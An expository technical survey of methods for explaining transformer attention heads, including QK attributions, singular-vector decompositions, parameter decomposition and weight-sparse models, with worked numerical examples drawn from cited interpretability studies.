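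|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Comma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Start token (lacks the feature) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Together, the two heads carry information from the name and ignore the comma. Viewed separately, head 1 seems to copy from commas and head 2 seems to suppress them. Each head's weight tables would be accurate, but a description based on either head alone would be misleading.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported preliminary evidence that some behaviors are spread across several heads. They trained a network to reproduce one layer of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features, each of which moved information between positions using its own learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for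 the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. A separate experiment suggested that some behaviors also span layers, because a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

Both comparisons are indirect, since a learned network may use mixtures of heads even if the original model doesn't organize its computation that way. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that attention superposition occurs but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They also doubted whether existing toy models of it capture something real heads do.

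A head can have several jobs without superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write each behavior in a different direction, so later layers can tell the behaviors apart from that head's output alone. In principle, one could split the line-width head into three simpler heads and check that together they reproduce its output. If behaviors are also spread across several heads, the right units to study might be parameter components that span heads. Even those could be hard to interpret, because a behavior such as copying uses many directions at once, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything that uses more than a few.

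## How can an attention pattern be explained on a particular input?

Explaining why an attention head attended to one word in one text is a smaller task than describing everything the head does on any text. Running the model on that one text gives the head's exact input vectors, and the QK matrix determines how they combine into attention scores.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph maps the steps that led a model to one prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from features instead of neurons. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of their tests. For each prompt, they therefore added the transcoder's errors back in.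 They also froze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature on that prompt is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors, and these contributions are the edges of the graph.

Because the patterns are frozen, the graph shows that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. Sometimes this hardly matters, but in other cases, Ameisen and colleagues write, it makes the graphs "essentially useless".

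One such case is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it attributes the answer to the word's presence in the prompt. It leaves out the role of the first "Aunt", which an analysis of induction heads in a two-layer model would have found.

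A reader who knows about induction heads can guess the missing step there, but the step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. When asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on and just after the letter B, but it doesn't show how the model chose that option over the other two, because the model made the choice through attention. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that were active on correct answers. They showed by intervention that these features mattered, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

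### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues filled this gap with QK attributions, which divide an attention score among pairs of features. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model and record the residual vectors that the head reads at the query position and at the source position.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to write each vector as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error: x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q and x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_k. Here f_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i and c_j measure how active the features are at the two positions.
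3. Substitute both sums into x_q^T W_QK x_k / √d_head and multiply out. Each pair of features contributes a_i c_j (f_i^T W_QK f_j) / √d_head, and further terms involve the bias or the errors.
4. Sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

Because the score is bilinear, the terms add up to it exactly. (If the model normalizes its vectors first, one applies the normalization to each feature direction, with the divisor fixed at its recorded value.)

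Suppose the second "Aunt" has two active features, "aunt or uncle mentioned" with activation 2 and "sadness" with activation 1. "Sally" has two, "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 3 and "first name" with activation 2. These made-up numbers show how each pair of features might contribute to the score. The number in brackets is f_i^T W_QK f_j / √d_head.

| Query feature | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "First name" (2) |
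|---|---|---|
| "Aunt or uncle mentioned" (2) | 2 × 3 × (0.5) = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × (0.25) = 1.0 |
| "Sadness" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × (0.1) = 0.2 |

The four pairs contribute 3.9. If the bias and error terms add 0.6, the score is 4.5, and two-thirds of it comes from a single pair.

The bracketed numbers depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so they stay the same in every text. They are like entries of a QK circuit, with features in place of tokens. The activations, which come from running the model, determine which entries matter. If a hundred features are active at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had foreseen this quadratic growth as a drawback of the approach. Sorting the pairs makes the list readable, but a short list can omit many small terms that add up to a large total.

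Several pairs of features can also contribute independently. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to complete the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features at the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features at the source, and that features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. A single direction on each side couldn't produce this combination, because if both matches used the same directions, the cross terms would be strong too.

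### Finding the heads that matter

Haiku 3.5 has many heads, so explaining a pattern has to start with finding which heads carried the relevant information. The graphs from *Circuit Tracing* don't show these heads. Two features several layers apart may be connected through any of a huge number of chains of heads.

Kamath and colleagues therefore inserted features as checkpoints at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. They considered training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, training them on the outputs of the attention layers, or replacing each attention layer with a transcoder whose features move between positions using mixtures of the original heads' patterns. They chose the residual stream because errors accumulated across layers with the other two methods. The disadvantage is that edges passing through an MLP layer are no longer linear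 and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

With a checkpoint at every layer, the part of an edge that passes through attention is a sum with one term per head. For a source feature at position j with activation a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature at position i with activation a_t and direction v_t, head h contributes

A^h_ij a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV^h v_s)

Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading, which combines how much a head attended with how well its OV matrix turns the source feature into the target feature. They look for heads with large loadings on an important edge and then use QK attributions to explain why those heads attended where they did.

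Another approach replaces the attention layers with learned units that are easier to interpret. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, using replacements trained by the research group OpenMOSS. Each attention unit comes with a list of the feature pairs that contributed most to where it attends. These lists explain the attention of the replacement units, which may form their patterns differently from the original heads.

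### What QK attributions found in Haiku 3.5

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had attended from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", matching a "first name" feature with a "title preceding name" feature, and had written at the "Sally" position that the previous token was "Aunt".

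To test this account, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where these heads computed their keys. This didn't change what the heads would copy from "Sally", so any effect had to come from attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. The number of heads may exaggerate how widely this job is spread across the model, because later heads seem to compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When the researchers froze all other heads' patterns, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

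In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features. Part of the score came from the constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. According to Luger and colleagues, the query feature that paired with "correct answer" indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the model's responses supported this mechanism. They couldn't determine how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because the inputs from other tokens to the "correct answer" features were lost in reconstruction errors.

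Another prompt asked in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), and the model answered "grand". An attribution graph already showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but it didn't show what caused the reversal. The heads on this edge responded to an "opposite" feature at the query. When the researchers suppressed it, the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing "adjective" features at the source had a similar but smaller effect.

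Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Fairly similar features on "banana" contributed to the answer in both versions, but through different heads. "Yellow" at the query and "banana" at the source raised the attention scores of one group, the concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Each group's OV matrices then pushed the model toward a different answer. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

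The same heads also helped check the sum 18 + 5 = 23. A feature for numbers that are 5 apart was active at "23" and combined with "5" to raise the concordance heads' scores. When the question had a 6 instead of the 5, the combination favored the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the right total.

In this case, the weights alone gave a consistent picture, since the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Averaged over all directions v of length 1, v^T W_QK v equals the sum of the eigenvalues divided by d_model, so when the query and source vectors are alike, a concordance head tends to give a higher score and a discordance head a lower one. But the researchers had to run the model to learn that the heads compare fruit with colors or numbers with sums, because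 the eigenvalues don't show this.

Luger and colleagues also used HeadVis to compute QK attributions for a head that attended from "gleam", in a poem, to the line break after "dream". The feature pair with the largest attribution matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, so it worked like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. This would be hard to see in a table relating "gleam" to a line break.

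### Why a score is only part of the explanation

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the attention a token gets after the softmax depends on its score relative to the others. Suppose the "Aunt Sally" text also contains "Tom", who has the "first name" feature with activation 2 but isn't an uncle. If the bias and error terms are the same for both names, Tom's score is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. With scores of 4.5 and 1.8, Sally gets 94% of the attention split between the two names. The "first name" pairs add 1.2 to her score but don't put her ahead of Tom, because they add the same amount to his.

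If we add "Aunt Lucy", with the same features as Sally, the list of pairs for Sally stays the same, but Sally's share of the attention falls to 48%.

Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every source, including negative ones, so they have the information needed to explain this competition. But they have to look manually for the sources or inhibiting features that matter. A year later, Luger and colleagues listed the same gap. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues would have missed such a rule because they had studied only one query token and one source token at a time.

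Position is also missing. If a text mentions several aunts, a previous-token head at "Sally" should attend to the nearest "Aunt", but the features for "first name" and "title preceding name" may be equally active for a more distant "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues left this question open.

Jermyn and colleagues had tried to include the softmax from the start. In their method, QK diagonalization, a network learns matched pairs of query and key features, so that each query feature interacts only with its own key feature. The network adds up the pairs' scores, applies the softmax and is trained to reproduce the head's whole attention pattern. This avoids the quadratic number of pairs, but the early results were mixed. About a thousand features for various forms of induction, for instance on surnames, accounted for almost all of the reconstruction. The researchers struggled to reproduce the patterns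 accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and suspected that features using a single direction on each side weren't enough.

### Taking the basis from the weights

QK attributions depend on features that a sparse autoencoder learned from activations. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, took their directions from the QK matrix itself. A singular value decomposition writes the score, before division by √d_head, as

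x_q^T W_QK x_k = Σ_m s_m (u_m^T x_q)(v_m^T x_k)

Each term pairs one query-side direction, u_m, with one source-side direction, v_m, and s_m is the pair's singular value. A head of width 64 has 64 terms. Unlike a QK attribution, this decomposition has no cross terms, because each u_m interacts only with its own v_m. To handle the constant terms in GPT-2's queries and keys, the researchers added a coordinate equal to 1 to every vector.

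These directions may not mean anything, but there is some reason to expect them to. Among rank-one matrices with norm 1, the one that gives a pair of vectors the highest score has its two directions along those vectors. Training a head to match certain features could therefore align its singular vectors with them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* later reported theoretical and experimental evidence that this tends to happen when the model represents features as directions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, offer another way to split the space that queries and keys share. Their method uses statistics of the query and key vectors, and has identified subspaces for semantic categories in large language models.

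In GPT-2 small, Franco and Crovella found that a few terms were usually large and positive, while the rest largely cancelled out. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. For example, if a head's terms were 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, its score would be 13, and they would keep 9 and 5 and discard the rest, which add up to −1. The discarded terms aren't all small, so a change to one of them could still affect the score.

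By this rule, heads usually used 20 or fewer of their 64 terms, and often only two or three. The main test was again the IOI task, but heads also used few terms on ordinary text. The inhibition head 8.6 used about the same six terms across prompts. The previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term, perhaps because recognizing adjacent positions needs little information. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many terms, as expected of a head that must compare whole token identities.

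The researchers then traced these signals back to the earlier heads that wrote them. Starting from three mover heads, they measured how much each earlier head wrote along the directions the later head used, and kept the heads responsible for at least 70% of the total. They repeated the process for each head they kept, as long as it gave more than half of its attention to one token. When they didn't restrict the measurement to a few directions, almost every earlier head seemed to contribute something.

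Over 256 prompts, the heads on the most frequent connections matched the known IOI circuit with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Some heads outside the known circuit may take part in the task. Head 2.8, for instance, which earlier work on the task hadn't discussed, attended to the verb and fed both 4.11 and 8.6.

Interventions gave more direct support. Franco and Crovella removed the signal on a single connection, which changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1% and barely changed its direction. For almost every connection they tested, removing the signal made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better.

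### Comparing each source with the others

Franco and Crovella's next method, presented in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), searches for the signals that caused a head to attend to a particular source. It looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

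An answer has to take competing sources into account, but the softmax makes it hard to divide the credit for an attention weight among components. Franco and Crovella replaced the weight with a simpler quantity, relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of all other permitted sources:

relative attention = x_q^T W_QK (x_k − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average of the other sources' vectors. Relative attention is linear in each of its two vectors, so we can split it over singular vectors and earlier components as before. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. In the example with Sally and Tom, Sally's relative attention is 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7. All of it comes from the "name of an aunt or uncle" pairs (3.0 − 0.3), because the "first name" pairs add equally to both scores.

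If a source gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. With n sources, a share above 1/n means the source's exponentiated score is above the average of the others' exponentiated scores. That average is at least the exponential of the others' average score, so the source's score is above their average.

A source can have high relative attention without getting much of the attention. Suppose three sources have scores of 2, 3 and −10. The first has a relative attention of 2 − (−3.5) = 5.5 but gets only 27% of the attention, less than an equal share of one third. Its relative attention is high only because the average includes the third source, which gets almost no attention. A signal that lowers the third source's score would seem important, although removing it might hardly change the attention weights.

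The method found small subspaces in GPT-2 small and other models, and intervening on the signals affected performance. It also partly explained attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that heads attend to when attending to other tokens wouldn't be useful. Franco and Crovella found control signals that steer heads towards the sink. These signals were in the source token's vector in GPT-2 small and the query token's vector in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

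Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, went back to the actual softmax. Their method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate and estimates how much it affects the attention weight. It removes the most important candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. On the IOI task, the resulting circuits were much smaller on average:

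| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Removing the signals in the smaller circuits was still enough to stop the heads from attending, so many of the earlier connections were probably unnecessary. Part of the reduction in size comes from using more precise candidates rather than from handling the softmax correctly. ACC++ also can't explain why an MLP layer wrote an important signal, because the trace stops at that layer.

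### From one prompt to many

The singular vectors of W_QK are the same for every text, but which ones matter depends on the head's input vectors. Franco and Crovella noted in 2024 that this dependence on the input distinguishes their approach from composition scores, which use only the weights. However, each explanation covers a single prompt, so a general account of a head requires combining many explanations.

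Adding up results from different prompts can mix different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues instead traced a circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups that depended on the wording of the sentence.

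Mover head 9.9 appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads added a signal at "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 added a matching signal at "to". When the recipient came first, the signals were described in terms of more general repetition and parallel structure. Head 9.9's weights were the same in both cases, so its QK matrix alone wouldn't show which signals it used for a given sentence.

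These descriptions are suggestive at best. One language model wrote them and a second one judged them. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A collection of explanations can also miss a limit that none of its prompts tests. QK attributions on individual examples did not reveal the 1986 cutoff in the Haiku 3.5 head that links year tokens. Luger and colleagues found it only by trying one year after another in the same sentence.

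## Can a model's weights be decomposed or trained so that they become readable?

The matrices in a language model don't correspond neatly to its functions, because one attention head can serve several functions and several heads can jointly serve one. A head's singular vectors don't solve this, because they describe only that head and don't capture what later layers do with its output. Researchers have therefore tried rewriting a trained model's weights as a sum of simpler parts, or training a new model under constraints that keep its weights simple.

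### Splitting a trained model into parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, took the first route with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

Each term u_c v_c^T is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that multiplies u_c by the dot product of its input with v_c. The remainder Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, and training keeps it small. A singular value decomposition has a similar form, but VPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

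The aim is that only a few subcomponents matter at any one position in a text. A second neural network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g_c at that position, from 0 to 1. If g_c is 0, one should be able to remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. If g_c is 1, it has to stay at full strength. To check these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

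m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. It then runs the model with the altered weights and compares the predictions with the original ones. Some values of r_c are random, while an adversarial search chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

The adversarial search matters because removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose that on some text one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be counted as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, and the adversarial search looks for cases like this. The search also rules out a trivial decomposition with one custom-made component for every training text, because switching on the components for other texts would spoil the output.

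Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including the embeddings. They left the embeddings whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 possible subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were used. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one position. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number used hardly changed. This suggests that the number used depends more on the model than on the method's settings.

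The decomposition reproduces the model well with all its parts and less well with only the important ones. The last column shows how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept (without Δ) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
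| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The adversarial results are weaker. The KL divergence between the altered and original predictions (which is zero if they agree exactly) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25 after 160 steps. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

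### Two measures of interaction

The subcomponents of W_Q and W_K also split up the attention score. For head h, write W_Q^h = Σ_c u_c^h v_c^T and W_K^h = Σ_d y_d^h z_d^T. The model uses rotary position encoding, so let R_τ be the rotation for two tokens τ positions apart. Leaving out the remainders and the division by √d_head, the score is

Σ_c Σ_d (v_c^T x_q) ((u_c^h)^T R_τ y_d^h) (z_d^T x_k)

This is the same kind of expansion as a QK attribution, but with parts of the weights in place of features. Because v_c does not depend on the head h, a single query subcomponent reads the same direction for every head in the layer and can affect all their scores.

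The static interaction strength of a pair is the middle factor, adjusted for the lengths of the two reading directions:

± |v_c| |z_d| (u_c^h)^T R_τ y_d^h

The static measure gives a curve over distance for each pair of query and key subcomponents in each head, and Bushnaq and colleagues standardize it within each head. The weights alone don't determine its sign, because reversing both u_c and v_c leaves the subcomponent unchanged but reverses the sign of the product. They therefore use a little data, taking the sign from the average of v_c^T x_q on texts where the subcomponent is important, and do the same on the key side.

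The data-dependent interaction strength is the whole term for a given text, including v_c^T x_q and z_d^T x_k. It measures whether a possible interaction occurs and how much it adds to the score. For example, v_c and z_d might have length 1 and the middle factor might be 0.5. If v_c^T x_q is 4 and z_d^T x_k is 3, the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the score. If z_d^T x_k is 0, the pair adds nothing, although its static strength is the same.

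### Previous tokens and the word "it"

The model's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. The largest query subcomponent, 1.attn.q:316, is important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, 1.attn.k:329, is important on 99.8%. In several heads, their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. One would expect this pattern from a mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

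Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by ablating 1.attn.q:316. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. But ablating 1.attn.q:316 also removes its interaction with 1.attn.k:119, which responds to punctuation and line breaks and works mostly over longer distances. So they also ran a test that removed only the term for 1.attn.q:316 and 1.attn.k:329 from the attention scores, and this alone destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

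A conventional analysis would have picked out head 1.1 as the layer's previous-token head, since it gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Most of the other heads take part too. None of the layer's query or key subcomponents has all its weight in a single head. Weights spread over several heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation, but the ablation supports it in this case. (The researchers reserve the term attention superposition for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads.)

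The second example depends more on the text. Subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is because it has strong static interactions with two key subcomponents, 1.attn.k:218, which responds to "it", and 1.attn.k:485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Neither key subcomponent responds strongly to "she", so after that word the query subcomponent has little to match.

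Together, 1.attn.q:308 and 1.attn.k:218 detect "it" followed by one of these verbs, mostly through head 1.3 and to a lesser extent head 1.5. The detector can also attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because it matches two kinds of word regardless of the grammar between them.

So VPD helps explain where heads attend, using units that many texts share. Like QK attributions, it explains attention scores more directly than attention patterns. For instance, the interaction with punctuation should affect most heads, but several of them attend noticeably only to nearby punctuation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that contributions from other pairs may outweigh this interaction.

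### What the decomposition leaves out

VPD requires running the model on a large body of text, both to find the subcomponents and to learn which words they respond to, so it is not static weight reading. By its stated dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has about 400 million parameters in its layers alone, six times as many as the model it analyzes. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the text would be a problem, because nothing in the training would single out the weights behind it. The decomposition may still predict behavior on new text better than a description of activations does, but that depends on robustness, which was lacking in the adversarial tests.

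A small circuit can also be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when only they are used at the relevant positions. Two of them, in the last attention layer, carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost". But when other subcomponents were partly switched on in the worst combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for a circuit that could withstand such tests gave 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but the full model also has to suppress other answers.

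The researchers traced which subcomponents influence which others but did not work out the functions that connect them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the resulting graph. They also haven't studied how subcomponents in different attention layers combine. Their procedure for combining subcomponents into larger mechanisms only groups those that are important at the same position, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key are computed at different positions. An earlier version of parameter decomposition did identify induction heads, but in a toy model.

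As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. They chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emotion. The edit worked to some extent, though not as well as a standard fine-tuning method.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Anyone training a model can make its weights simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations at many points in the network, so that only about one in four was nonzero.

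Weight sparsity gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so a sparse model can't use just any set of axes. Each neuron also reads from and writes to only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (such as neurons and individual query, key or value channels) that could still perform the task when all other nodes' activations were replaced with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

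Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records its type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is roughly the same whatever the final token contains, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model. They are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without examples of the task.

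Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. Its first head has a query close to zero, so it gives every source position about the same score and averages a signal that marks opening brackets across the text. This average measures nesting depth, and a second head uses it as its query. The second head's softmax includes a fixed term that competes for attention, so the head becomes active only when the depth is large enough to outweigh that term.

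If this explanation is right, the model should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones. Counting each opening bracket as 1, the average over 8 tokens is 0.125 for a flat list with one bracket and 0.25 for a nested list with two. But a nested list with two brackets among 32 tokens averages only 0.063, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the model does close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment causes the model to use too many closing brackets.

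The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value. A later head uses the name as both query and key to find that position and retrieve the type. This is K-composition, as in an induction head. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly interpretable, and they doubt that anyone could trace it or the bracket circuit without examples of the tasks.

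A few readable connections explain where the heads attend in these three circuits, but the researchers chose the circuits because they seemed simple. They tested the circuits by replacing activations with averages, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. Bushnaq and colleagues' warning about small circuits probably applies here, since nobody has searched for the worst combination of the omitted parts.

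*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. The same weight can take part in many circuits, so explaining its role in one doesn't explain what it does elsewhere. The study found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

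They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with learned maps between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sparse model could help explain a dense one.

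### Making a head's values readable

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) makes a much smaller change. It replaces an attention head's usual values, W_V x, with σ(W_V x), where the sigmoid function σ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry can then act as a detector for how strongly some property holds at a token. Additional training penalties push the detectors to respond to few contexts and to output values close to 0 or 1.

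Putting a sigmoid between W_V and W_O gives single rows of W_V a fixed meaning, because in general one can no longer multiply W_V by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse without changing the head's output. However, W_O and W_V then no longer multiply into a single OV matrix, and path expansion stops at the sigmoid as it does at a neuron.

Oskin constrains what a head detects and leaves W_O free to determine what it writes. An earlier attempt did the reverse, tying each head's output to the vocabulary to show which tokens it promoted. The heads then learned to write the same thing everywhere, in effect raising the logits of common words, so their readable output carried no information about the text.

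In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62% of the value entries became selective detectors, with higher proportions in the deepest layers. The designs scored about the same as a conventional model on standard language tests, but one version did worse on a measure of prediction quality, and Oskin trained each design only once. Some mixtures of constrained and ordinary heads failed to train stably.

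None of this explains where heads attend, because the queries, keys and softmax are the same as in a standard transformer. Oskin considers the attention pattern already readable because it can be plotted, but a plot shows only where a head attended on one text, not why.

### Is bilinearity the obstacle?

An attention score multiplies a query-side vector by a source-side vector, so one might suspect that this multiplication is what makes the weights hard to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, provide evidence against this. They studied MLP layers that contain a similar multiplication and no other non-linear function:

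MLP(x) = P ((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Such layers perform almost as well as those in current language models. For any output direction u, the layer's output along u is x^T Q x, where Q is a fixed matrix computed from P, W, V and u. The same vector stands on both sides, so one can replace Q by the average of Q and Q^T without changing the result. This symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i and real eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

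output along u = Σ_i λ_i (e_i^T x)²

Suppose x_1 measures negation, x_2 measures negative sentiment, and the output is x_1 x_2, which is large only if both are present. The eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the formula becomes

x_1 x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)²/4 − (x_1 − x_2)²/4

With negation alone, at strength 1, the two terms are 1/4 and −1/4, so they cancel. With both at strength 1, the terms are 1 and 0.

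Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. A feature that promotes words such as "good" activates when a negation and negative sentiment occur together. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and the two terms together correlate at 0.66 with the feature's activation. They picked this example by hand, but two eigenvectors also approximated most of the features they tested in models with up to 16 layers, with correlations above 0.75 on texts where the features were active.

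Multiplying two inputs therefore doesn't by itself make weights unreadable. The matrix Q is fixed and has a useful decomposition. So does W_QK, but its decomposition uses singular vectors instead of eigenvectors because it multiplies two different vectors. *Tucker Attention* (2026) combines the query-key weights of all heads into one fixed three-dimensional array, mainly to compress them.

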